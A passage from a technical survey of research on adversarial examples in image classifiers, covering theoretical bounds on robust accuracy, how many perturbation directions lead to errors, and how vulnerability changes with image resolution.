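The expansion of any region the search finds is an upper bound on the smallest expansion, so a better search could only lower these figures. Most of each figure in the last column is the error assumed at the start. At the usual budgets, the attack adds about half a percentage point on MNIST and one point on CIFAR-10.

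Mahloujifar and colleagues had compared their estimates with two adversarially trained networks from 2018. On MNIST, the network's error under attack was 10.7%, which seemed close to the unavoidable error of 8.3% estimated using boxes. The better method, which uses a flat boundary, puts the unavoidable error below 2%, so the network was much further from the limit than it had seemed. On CIFAR-10, the gap was already wide, with a network error of 53% and an unavoidable error of 29% estimated using boxes.

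The results are similar in ℓ2, where the concentration theorems are strongest. For MNIST perturbations of length 1.5 (13.7/255 per pixel), Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated an unavoidable error of 2.1%, while the most robust classifier they knew of had an error of 20%.

These estimates use the error region definition, which doesn't count an attack that changes what the picture shows, so they can't detect classes that lie too close together.

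The regions, such as the brightest 5% of pictures, are also unlike the mistakes of real classifiers. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds the condition that the error region must contain images with sufficiently uncertain labels. This rules out some regions, so it can raise the true minimum but not lower it.

### Pairs of images that no classifier can get right

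In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) measured how close classes are to each other. If a 3 and a 7 are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker can change each by up to ε and turn both into the same picture. The classifier has to give that picture one label, so it must get either the 3 or the 7 wrong.

Suppose a dataset contains four 3s and four 7s, and that two of the 3s each lie within 2ε of a different 7. Every classifier then makes at least two mistakes in eight, an error of 25%. If both 3s are close only to the same 7, a classifier can misclassify just that 7, so the minimum is one mistake in eight. In general, the minimum number of mistakes equals the largest number of such pairs that share no image. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier always achieves this minimum. For probability distributions, pairing becomes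 the optimal transport problem of finding how much of one class can be matched with the other without moving anything farther than 2ε.

They applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes, which were 3s and 7s for MNIST and cats and horses (classes 3 and 7) for CIFAR-10. In ℓ∞, the minimum error for MNIST was zero at every budget below 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. For CIFAR-10, the minimum error stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2 (51/255), more than six times the usual budget.

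The bound was more informative in ℓ2, where it rose above zero for smaller perturbations. Adversarially trained networks still had error above the bound, and training failed completely at a perturbation length of 3.8 on MNIST (35/255 per pixel) and 1.5 on CIFAR-10 (6.9/255). Reducing the best possible classifier to guessing took a much longer perturbation on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and the researchers concluded that the CIFAR-10 classes were better separated. Part of that difference comes from image size, since the same per-pixel change is twice as long on CIFAR-10.

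### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of any other class. They also included SVHN and a subset of ImageNet classes. The table's second column gives twice the usual budget, the distance at which two images can become indistinguishable. Yang and colleagues used smaller budgets than usual for MNIST (0.1) and ImageNet (0.005).

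| Images | Twice the usual budget | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.6 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.031 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is larger than twice the budget, although the researchers left out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. MNIST has the smallest relative margin, and a budget of 0.4 would be too large for its closest pair.

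They also proved that if any two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation of size r. This classifier gives an image the label of the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A perturbation of size r changes each of these distances by at most r, so the image's own class stays at least as close as any other. In CIFAR-10, the distance between the closest two images from different classes would allow an r of up to about 27/255.

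The classifier in this proof needs the distance to every possible image of a class, including those nobody has photographed. Applied to only a training set, the same rule is nearest-neighbour classification, which can mislabel a new image even when all the known images are far apart. Large ℓ∞ distances are also easy to obtain, because two images are far apart if just one of their thousands of values differs a lot.

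### How a finite sample can hide a limit

Pairing and distance measurements both depend on finding close images in the dataset, so they will miss an overlap between two classes if the sample is sparse.

The invented classes with independent pixels, used earlier to illustrate the linear argument, are an extreme case. Without an attack, the best classifier has an error of 0.1% at MNIST's image size. Bhagoji and colleagues derived the exact minimum error under attack for bell-shaped classes like these, which is 6% here at a budget of 2.8/255. At 5.6/255, the attacker can erase the difference between the classes, so every classifier has an error of 50%. But the chance that two sampled images are close enough to pair is below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰, so the pairing method would give a minimum error of zero with any sample that could ever exist.

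Photographs vary in far fewer ways than independent pixels do, but still in too many for CIFAR-10 to sample densely. Counting neighbours puts the dataset's intrinsic dimension at about 28. In 28 dimensions, it would take hundreds of trillions of times as many images to reduce the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour from 0.212 to 0.063. The gaps between classes in CIFAR-10's 60,000 images are therefore weak evidence about whether the classes themselves overlap.

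Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't prove perfect robustness is possible on the full distribution. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets, and they still expect high robust accuracy to be possible on those sets. It is possible for a classifier that already has the right answers for the test images, but a network has to learn those answers from other images.

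The concentration estimates are less prone to this problem. Prescott and colleagues tested each flat boundary on about 30,000 new images, so the sampling error is only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. More flexible regions can fit a sample too closely. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for example, the best arrangement of 40 boxes gave an unavoidable error of 13.7% on the images used to place them and 18.1% on new ones.

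### What robustness requires of the classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the full distribution of images must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer uses the idea of a localized class, which has all but a small share δ of its probability in a region of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C is a constant. They call such a class "concentrated", but this is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, which is strongest when images are spread out.

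They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized. If the classes are equally common, all of them must be, although a larger share of each may then lie outside its region. The proof uses the ℓ2 norm and scales the images to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Let A be the region that the classifier labels "cat", and let S be the part of A that lies at least ε inside its boundary. Every cat picture that the classifier labels robustly is in S. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about volumes, says that surrounding a set with a margin of width ε increases the nth root of its volume by at least the nth root of the volume of a ball of radius ε. Adding this margin to S never goes beyond A, so

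Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(S)^(1/n) + ε·Vol(unit ball)^(1/n).

Since A fits inside the unit ball, we can replace the ball's volume with that of A and the inequality still holds. Rearranging it gives Vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ·Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε)·Vol(A).

The smallest ball containing the cube of all possible images has radius √n/2, so a per-pixel change of 2/255 corresponds to an ε of 4/255, or 0.0157. At this ε, the robust part of a class's region can fill less than 10⁻²¹ of the region at CIFAR-10's size and less than 10⁻¹⁰³³ at ImageNet's. If the classifier only has to withstand changes of a fixed ℓ2 length, ε falls as 1/√n and this maximum fraction shrinks much more slowly, roughly as exp(−2√n) for a length of 1. A class must be exponentially localized only if the classifier has to tolerate the same per-pixel change at every image size.

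The condition is easy to meet, even with volumes that small. Keeping every pixel value below 0.984 would shrink the cube by the same factor. Natural images are surely much more restricted than that, so we learn little from the finding that they must be localized. The theorem also covers trivial classifiers. If 95% of the pictures are dogs, a program that always answers "dog" is robust on 95% of them.

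Two classes could be localized in the same small region, so Pal and colleagues added a separation condition. Each class must have its own region, and at most a small share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of another class's region. A classifier then exists whose error under attack is at most δ + γ. It labels as "cat" everything within ε of the cat region, except points that are also within ε of another region. A cat picture that lies in the cat region and more than 2ε from all the others keeps its label after any change of size ε.

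The second proof relies only on separation, not on the volume of the regions. The theorem of Yang and colleagues also relies on separation, but this proof allows a few images to violate it. It then follows that the regions have small volume, because a robust classifier requires this.

An example on the sphere shows that Shafahi and colleagues' theorem may not guarantee adversarial examples when data are localized. One class surrounds a fixed point, with distances from that point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density rises without limit towards the point, so its density bound U is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. A flat boundary around the small cap separates the classes perfectly. An attacker who can move an image by 0.01 reaches this boundary from only 10% of the first class, however large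 n is.

Pal and colleagues built a robust classifier for images that lie near a few flat subspaces, but they don't say how to find one in general. Their classifier reconstructs an image from a small number of training images and takes a vote among their labels. On MNIST, it withstood some large perturbations that defeated randomised smoothing, a standard defence that votes over noisy copies of an image. The test conditions favoured the new classifier, because the attacks stayed inside the region where its robustness was guaranteed.

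### How far current networks are from these limits

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests trained networks with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) used RobustBench's records of 98 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the newest from 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluated ten networks from the leaderboard and described the best, a 2023 network with 70.7% robust accuracy, as state of the art. Bartoldson and colleagues had already reported 73.7% in 2024, which was probably still the record in mid-2026.

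RobustBench doesn't rank MNIST classifiers. The MNIST figure below comes from the 2018 network that Mahloujifar and colleagues used for comparison, and later networks have probably done better.

| | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of a trained network | 89.3% (2018) | 73.7% (2024) |
| Accuracy that measured concentration still allows | 98.2% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy that pairing still allows, two classes only | 100% | 100% |

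The concentration figures are for classifiers with error rates of about 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10 without an attack, so a more accurate classifier could exceed them. The CIFAR-10 record is still 20 percentage points below the concentration figure.

Some of that gap comes from images that also mislead people. Bartoldson and colleagues' small panel could not reliably label the attacked images that account for about 7 of the network's 26 percentage points of error. For roughly 3 of those 7 points, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network. A classifier could in principle keep the original label for such an image, but its label would then differ from the one people give.

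Concentration adds perhaps one more percentage point, so the data seem to explain at most about a third of the remaining error. People could still see the correct object in the other 1,900 or so misclassified images, which suggests that the sparse sample isn't hiding severe overlap between the classes. However, the attacks targeted the network, and attacks designed to confuse people might have made more of the images ambiguous.

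The data are even less likely to explain adversarial examples when the perturbations are too small to see. With a budget of 2/255, concentration adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the assumed error, and a change that people can't see will rarely alter what they think a picture shows.

A robust classifier may therefore exist for these images but be hard to learn from the available examples. Yang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks do much better on their training images than on new ones, whether or not the images are attacked. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to discourage overfitting, narrowed the gap.

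Training a robust classifier may take more examples when images are larger. Bhagoji and colleagues sharpened an earlier result by calculating the best possible performance from a limited number of examples for two classes with bell-shaped distributions. In one version of this problem, a fixed number of examples is enough for good ordinary accuracy at any input size n. But if the budget is a fixed fraction of the typical difference between the classes in each value, the number needed for robustness grows roughly as √n. At that rate, ImageNet-sized images would need about 14 times as many examples as MNIST-sized images.

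## How many directions lead to an error, 2023–2026

Comparing images of different sizes usually means changing the network, and often the pictures, along with n. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the image and the network and varying the directions in which the attacker can move. Between 2023 and 2026, four groups studied how many of the n directions around an image lead to a nearby error, and got very different answers.

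### Attacks in a random set of directions

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, studied how much less effective an attack is when the attacker can change the input in only some directions, such as when they control 50 of the 500 sensor readings a system uses. They derived a simple rule for this from a linear classifier.

To change the label, the attacker has to shift the classifier's score past the cutoff. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the values the attacker may change. A random tenth of the values has, on average, a tenth of the full sum, so the attacker needs ten times the budget. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the largest shift is ε times the Euclidean length of those weights. A random tenth of the values has, on average, a tenth of the full squared length,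 so the attacker needs √10, or about 3.2, times the budget.

The same reasoning works for any ℓp norm, which is the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of the absolute changes. The largest possible shift is ε times the ℓq norm of the permitted weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The qth power of that norm is a sum over the values, so a random subspace V, the set of directions open to the attacker, has on average a share dim V/n of it. Success therefore depends on the single quantity

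ε·(dim V/n)^(1/q).

The exponent 1/q is 1 for ℓ∞ and ½ for ℓ2. (The derivation treats the average of a root as the root of an average, which makes little difference when V has many dimensions.)

The two versions of the rule describe the same attack. Suppose that changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 is just enough to cause an error. This perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.22. An attacker who can change only 307 randomly chosen values has to change each by 10/255, which makes the perturbation about 3.2 times as long, at 0.69. With 12 values or fewer, each change would have to exceed the full range from black to white.

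Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, all with standard training. For each image, they picked a new random set of values, ran 16 steps of PGD on those values alone and checked whether the final label was wrong. They tried 32 budgets and 32 set sizes on the two smaller datasets, and eight of each on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They chose PGD's step size carefully because some standard settings left part of the budget unused.

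Each size of V gave a different curve of success against budget, but the curves nearly coincided on all three datasets when success was plotted against ε·(dim V/n) for ℓ∞ or ε·√(dim V/n) for ℓ2. Random patterns spread over the whole picture, tried on MNIST in ℓ2 only, gave similar results. The curves don't start at zero because they include images that the network misclassified before the attack, about 27% of the ImageNet photographs.

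Attack success fell substantially only when the attacker could use fewer than about a tenth of the directions. That threshold depends on the range of perturbation budgets tested, because an attack with a larger budget than it needs can lose many directions and still succeed.

The rule fails for the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. For this norm 1/q is zero, so the number of directions should make no difference. But the best ℓ1 attack on a linear classifier puts the whole budget on the value with the largest weight, and a small random set probably doesn't include that value. In the MNIST experiments, the curves for large sets converged, but attacks on small sets needed bigger budgets. Godfrey and colleagues estimated the difference by assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, the largest weight among a tenth of MNIST's values is about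 77% of the largest overall, so the budget has to rise by about 30%. The correction worked fairly well for the smallest sets but was too large for somewhat larger ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success sometimes fell as the ℓ1 budget rose, which suggests that PGD was not finding the best attacks.

### From directions to image size

Godfrey and colleagues see the close fit as support for the linear explanation of adversarial examples. They also suggest that attacking an image in k directions is effectively the same as attacking an image with only k values, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Limiting the attacker to k directions doesn't change the image's own score, because the classifier still uses all n values. A smaller image would also have a smaller score, as Tanay and Griffin pointed out in their objection to the linear argument. The experiment therefore measures how the attacker's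 influence grows with the number of directions, but not how the score the attacker has to overcome grows with n.

The ℓ2 rule gives a rough estimate of how many random directions an attacker needs for an imperceptible attack. If an unrestricted attack on an image with n pixels has length D, an attack in k random directions has length D√(n/k). People will miss the attack if its length is no more than c√n, where c is the largest per-pixel change they don't notice. The n cancels, so the attacker needs (D/c)² directions at any image size.

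With c at 2/255 and the mean distances that Shamir and colleagues measured, the estimate is about 1,460 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions but only 370 of ImageNet's 150,528. For MNIST it is about 16,600, far more than the 784 available, so even an unrestricted attack on a typical digit would be visible. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet distances come from tasks with two classes. The estimate assumes patterns spread over the whole picture, since people would easily spot the same perturbation packed into 370 pixel values.

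### Why random noise rarely works

Random noise moves an image in a single random direction, so the ℓ2 rule and the linear argument both imply that it must be about √n times as long as the shortest attack to cause an error. Only about 1/√n of the noise's length, or 1/55 for CIFAR-10, lies along the harmful direction, and nearly all the rest moves the image parallel to the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, noise ten times as long as the shortest attack crosses it only about once in 70 million tries.

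In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared noise with chosen perturbations on CIFAR-10. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. They attacked each image by computing the gradient once and moving along it until the label changed or the perturbation reached an ℓ2 length of 5. The attack worked on an average of about 90% of correctly classified test images across the 45 pairs, according to the paper's table, but the text gives 79%.

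For each test image they could get misclassified this way, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of four lengths. The table gives the share of these images for which at least one of the 2,000 changed the label.

| Length of the noise, relative to the attack | Mean over 45 pairs | Lowest and highest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0–0.3% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0–1.5% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 0.1–17% |
| 10 | 28% | 5–59% |

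In one example, an adversarial perturbation of 8.9/255 per pixel made the network classify a cat as an aeroplane. Random noise ten times as strong, at 89/255, made the cat hard to make out, but only 83 of the 2,000 noise patterns caused an error.

Even so, noise worked far more often than it would with a flat boundary, where 2,000 tries at ten times the length should fool the classifier on about one image in 35,000. One likely reason is that following a single gradient doesn't find the shortest attack. If the nearest error to the cat was at a distance of 0.6 rather than the 1.94 the attack needed, a flat boundary would account for the 83 successes. Noise would also work more often if the boundary came close to the image in many directions.

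Adding noise during training did not protect the networks. For nine of the pairs, Sutton and colleagues added random changes of up to ±1 to every pixel value at each training step. Mean test accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, but the attack still worked on 90% of correctly classified images, the same share as before. Milder noise of up to ±0.1 may have made the networks easier to fool, since the mean length of a successful attack fell for all nine pairs.

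### A model with both properties

Sutton and colleagues also proved that a classifier can be accurate, resist noise and still be vulnerable to small chosen perturbations. In their simplest model, each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The centres are 2h apart, and the classifier places a flat boundary midway between them. If the points are evenly spread through the balls, then:

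- the error rate is at most ½(1 − h²)^(n/2);
- a chosen perturbation of length s, where s is at least h and at most 1 + h, can cause an error on at least 1 − ½(1 − (s − h)²)^(n/2) of the points;
- a random perturbation of length up to s causes an error with probability at most (1 − (h/(1 + s))²)^(n/2).

For h = 0.1 and inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, the error rate is below one in 10 million. A chosen perturbation of length 0.15 causes an error on at least 98.9% of points, while a random one of length 1 causes an error at most 2.1% of the time.

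The balls overlap heavily, but nearly all their points lie close to the equator, so a typical point is about h from the boundary. An attacker can easily move a point that far, whereas random noise of length s moves it only about s/√n towards or away from the boundary.

The small gap h keeps random noise from revealing the errors. When the researchers used two half-balls that touch along the boundary, many points lay almost on it, and noise caused errors at a substantial rate that hardly changed with n. A small distance between the boundary and the data can therefore be enough for a classifier to pass tests with random noise, even if that distance is far too short to stop an attacker.

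The model also allows uneven classes, as long as their density is nowhere more than Aⁿ times that of evenly spread points. The bounds are useful only if A is extremely close to 1, though Sutton and colleagues call the requirement mild. With h = 0.1, the limit on the error rate guarantees nothing in high dimensions once A exceeds about 1.005. Photographs are probably packed too tightly to meet this condition, as they are for Shafahi and colleagues' theorem.

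### Searching for perpendicular perturbations

Sutton and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the boundary passes close to an image in only one or a few directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found many more. They searched for up to 50 perturbations per image, each time looking for the shortest one, in ℓ2, that changed the image's label and was at right angles to all the earlier ones. Every pixel value had to stay between 0 and 1.

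The experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two ResNet-50 networks that classified all of them correctly. One network had standard training, and the other had adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The search found 50 perpendicular perturbations for every image. The distance to an error rose most over the first few directions and slowly after that.

The table gives the share of the 100 images that kept their correct label when the attacker could move only along the first, second, fifth or tenth direction. (The paper scales these figures by each network's accuracy on clean images, and the table removes that factor.)

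| Training | ℓ2 length | Per-pixel change | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.1 | 0.5/255 | 54% | 66% | 83% | 88% |
| standard | 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 2% | 5% | 8% | 11% |
| adversarial | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 72% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| adversarial | 1 | 4.6/255 | 40% | 60% | 72% | 81% |
| adversarial | 2 | 9.2/255 | 3% | 6% | 15% | 19% |

An attacker limited to the tenth direction would still fool the standard network on 89% of images with a change of 1.2/255 per pixel. The true distances may be shorter, because the search may not find the shortest perturbation at each step. A much larger network with standard training had nearly the same distances.

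Paiton and colleagues also found errors close to the original images between these directions. For each image, they tried 100 random combinations of the directions they had found and measured how far they had to go before the label changed. The distance was usually not much longer than along the original directions, though occasionally it was. They excluded combinations that reached an error only outside the valid range of pixel values, up to 60% of them for the standard network, which may make the boundary look closer than it is along a typical combination.

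These results count against Szegedy and colleagues' early idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. A classifier with flat boundaries also couldn't produce them. In a linear classifier with ten classes, nine boundaries separate the correct class from the others. Moving at right angles to the direct paths to all nine never changes the label, so the search would find at most nine directions.

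Godfrey and colleagues' linear rule can still work well because a random set of directions nearly always partly aligns with the most harmful direction. The perpendicular search excludes that direction after the first step, so the boundary's curvature matters much more there.

Fifty directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 available, which helps to explain why random noise seldom causes these errors. On average, the noise has about 13% of its length within a given 50-dimensional subspace, so it must be about eight times as long as the shortest attack to match the attack's length there. This may partly explain why Sutton and colleagues' noise began to cause errors at five to ten times the length of the attack.

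### When the changes become visible

Paiton and colleagues report that the perturbations become noticeable at about the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network and beyond the 50th for the standard one. They don't describe a test on people, so these figures probably reflect their own judgement. The search on the standard network stopped at 50 directions, so imperceptible attacks may exist in many more.

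The figure for the adversarially trained network seems too high. A change of 2.3/255 per pixel along even the most harmful direction caused no error in 72% of the images, so most of the first perturbations were above the lower end of the likely threshold of visibility for photographs. The length of a perturbation also did not reliably predict what people would see. One altered ship could pass for a car at a length of 1.12, while an altered horse was still clearly a horse at 1.2.

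The search found far fewer directions on MNIST, with fewer than 30 for over 95% of the 500 digits tested. At an ℓ2 length of 2, a clearly visible 18/255 per pixel, the first direction fooled the standard network on 98% of digits, the fifth on 15% and the tenth on 5%. This is consistent with larger inputs having more directions that lead to errors, but Paiton and colleagues also found the search harder on MNIST because most pixels in a digit are close to black or white, so perturbations quickly leave the valid range.

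The same limits on pixel values had distorted earlier measurements, because some researchers had constructed perpendicular perturbations and then clipped the altered images to the valid range, which changes each perturbation's direction. Paiton and colleagues repeated two of these procedures on 100 images of digits and found that no two perturbations were exactly perpendicular after clipping.

### The region a network assigns to a class

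In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the whole region of images that a network assigns to a class. The region for "cat", for example, is every possible image to which the network gives a cat probability above 90%. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient that raises the cat probability, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, until the probability passed 90%.

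Their main measure of the region's dimension is the participation ratio. They find the perpendicular directions in which the samples vary, as in PCA, and the variance λ along each. The ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²).

It equals 1 if all the variance is in one direction and n if the variance is the same in all n directions. They also used the two-nearest-neighbour method, which gives only a lower limit in high dimensions because an accurate estimate would need an enormous number of samples.

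| Images or region | n | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural images of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| ImageNet, natural images of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |
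| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

CLIP is a network that matches pictures with written descriptions. The region of images it matched with a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like static.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region extending in almost every direction must come close to every image, so small perturbations can reach it. They illustrate this with an m-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the n-dimensional space of possible images. The squared difference between two random images averages 1/6 in each direction. An attacker has to cover the whole difference in the n − m directions in which the ellipsoid does not extend, so the expected squared distance to it is (n − m)/6, plus a term for its limited size in the other directions.

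In the example with CIFAR-10-sized images, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. But a squared distance of 50 is a length of 7.1, or 33/255 per pixel, a change people would easily see. The model supports the claim that distance falls as dimension rises, but it doesn't produce imperceptible adversarial examples.

The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions that were lower in dimension and farther from random noise images. ImageNet networks followed the same trend. In one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the regions for deer, dogs and horses had participation ratios of only 80 to 140, and images sampled from them looked recognisably like the animals.

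### Why dimension is a poor stand-in for volume

Salvatore and colleagues reason that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network must classify exponentially more images as "cat" than people would. The participation ratio can't show this, because it measures a region's shape, not its size. A cube with sides of 0.5 has the highest possible ratio, 3,072, but fills only about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the space of CIFAR-10-sized images. Shrinking it further wouldn't change the ratio. Salvatore and colleagues concede that dimension alone can't predict how far a random image is from a region.

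Strictly speaking, the regions of all 18 networks have the same dimension. If a network gives an image a cat probability of 95%, a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 90%. The region around that image therefore has all n dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. Robustness requires this, since the label has to stay the same under small changes in every direction. Networks can differ in how far their regions extend in each direction.

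The sampling method also makes the measured dimension depend on the distance to the region. The samples start as random noise, which varies equally in every direction and so has a ratio close to n. If a tiny change is enough to reach 90%, the final samples are still almost pure noise and their ratio stays close to n. A larger change can remove much of the noise. A short distance can therefore cause the high measured dimension, whereas the argument requires high dimension to cause the short distance.

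When standard networks classify a test image correctly, they often assign its class a probability of 95% or more, while robust networks typically assign 60–70%. The 90% cutoff therefore excludes many ordinary photographs from a robust network's region but few from a standard network's. Some of the difference in dimension could come from the robust networks' lower confidence.

The distances are easier to interpret because they don't require estimating a dimension, although they also depend on the cutoff. When Salvatore and colleagues started from natural images instead of noise, the distances to the truck region were slightly shorter, but across the networks they closely tracked the distances from noise.

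## The same photographs at four resolutions, 2026

The 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with large images and shrank them, so each larger version contained real detail that the smaller ones had lost. Earlier experiments had used enlarged digits and thumbnails.

### Three sets of images and 192 networks

VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators. The classifier has to identify which generator made each picture, regardless of what the picture shows, so it probably relies on faint traces left by the generator.

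The researchers used bilinear interpolation to reduce every image to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, so n ranged from 12,288 to 480,000. They trained a separate network for each size. Three of their four designs (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) started from weights learned on ImageNet. The fourth used CLIP's image encoder with its weights frozen and a small trainable classifier on top.

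They trained each design in four ways: standard training, adversarial training, and standard training on images cleaned by either JPEG compression or a denoising network. This gave 64 networks per dataset and 192 in total.

The attack was PGD with a budget too large to limit the perturbation. It followed the gradient until the label changed, with a step size chosen to keep the perturbation small. For each network, the researchers found the mean squared error (MSE) within which the attack fooled the network on 90% of the test images it had classified correctly. The MSE is the average of the squared per-pixel changes.

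### How much the required distortion fell

Earlier work suggests two reference cases. If a network tolerates the same per-pixel change at every size, as Shafahi and colleagues found for adversarially trained networks on enlarged digits, the MSE stays constant. If it tolerates the same ℓ2 length, as the calculations for random weights predict, the MSE falls in proportion to 1/n, or 39-fold between images of 64 and 400 pixels a side.

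For the most robust network at each size, the MSE fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and 23-fold on ResynthDB. (The paper gives two slightly different values for ResynthDB at 400 pixels. With the other value, the fall is 22-fold.) The table converts these results into per-pixel changes and ℓ2 lengths.

| Most robust network | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, per-pixel change | 6.6/255 | 2.6/255 | 2.2/255 | 1.7/255 |
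| VegSeed, ℓ2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, per-pixel change | 4.5/255 | 3.1/255 | 2.4/255 | 1.9/255 |
| Food-30, ℓ2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, per-pixel change | 2.2/255 | 1.6/255 | 0.6/255 | 0.4/255 |
| ResynthDB, ℓ2 length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Food-30 gives the clearest comparison, because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at all four sizes. The Food-30 result is about midway between the reference cases. The per-pixel change fell by a factor of 2.4 while the ℓ2 length rose by a factor of 2.6, so each changed roughly with the fourth root of n.

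The 15-fold drop on VegSeed depends heavily on one unusually robust EfficientNet at 64 pixels. ResNet-50 was the most robust at the three larger sizes, and its MSE fell only 5.6-fold from 64 to 400 pixels, the same as on Food-30.

ResynthDB is closer to the second reference case, with an ℓ2 length near 1 at every size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that size has a stronger effect when classification relies on weaker cues. This fits the linear example with independent pixels, in which a classifier that adds up many faint differences becomes easier to attack as n grows.

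The same trend appeared at other attack success rates. However, networks for small images made more mistakes on clean images, so under very weak attacks the networks for larger images could still classify more images correctly.

### Differences between networks

The figures for the most robust networks do not reflect the large differences between designs. The table shows how many times smaller the MSE was at 400 pixels than at 64.

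| Design | Food-30, standard | Food-30, adversarial | ResynthDB, standard | ResynthDB, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28 | 14 | 92 | 342 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 132 | 235 |
| EfficientNet | 14 | 13 | 8.4 | 23 |
| CLIP | 6.5 | 4.9 | 26 | 26 |

All 16 networks in the table became easier to fool as the images grew, which is strong evidence that the direction of the trend doesn't depend on one architecture, although its size clearly varies between architectures. For several ResynthDB networks, the per-pixel change required fell by more than 39-fold, so even the ℓ2 length of a successful attack got shorter. At 400 pixels, fooling the standard ResNet-50 took a per-pixel change of only 0.06/255, which would mostly disappear if someone saved the image in an ordinary 8-bit file.

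The adversarial training method may have contributed to the trend. During training, the attack took up to 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this version of PGD, the attack could move an image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 2. That allows a per-pixel change of 4.6/255 at 64 pixels but only 0.7/255 at 400, so the networks for larger images trained against much fainter attacks.

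Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that strong enough adversarial training removed the effect of image size on vulnerability in enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Testing real photographs with the same per-pixel training budget at every size would show whether this also holds when larger images contain more detail. The training budget cannot explain the whole trend, though, because the trend also appeared with standard training.

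The CLIP results are harder to interpret because the researchers resized every image to 224×224 before it reached the encoder. The encoder received 150,528 values whether the original was 64 or 400 pixels wide. Its input was almost the same at 256 and 400 pixels, yet the MSE for standard training on Food-30 fell 1.8-fold between those sizes. The number of encoder inputs didn't change, so it can't explain the fall. The cause may be how resizing affects a perturbation.

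Pretraining could also have helped some image sizes more than others, because the ImageNet weights suit objects at certain scales. Training from scratch would have avoided this.

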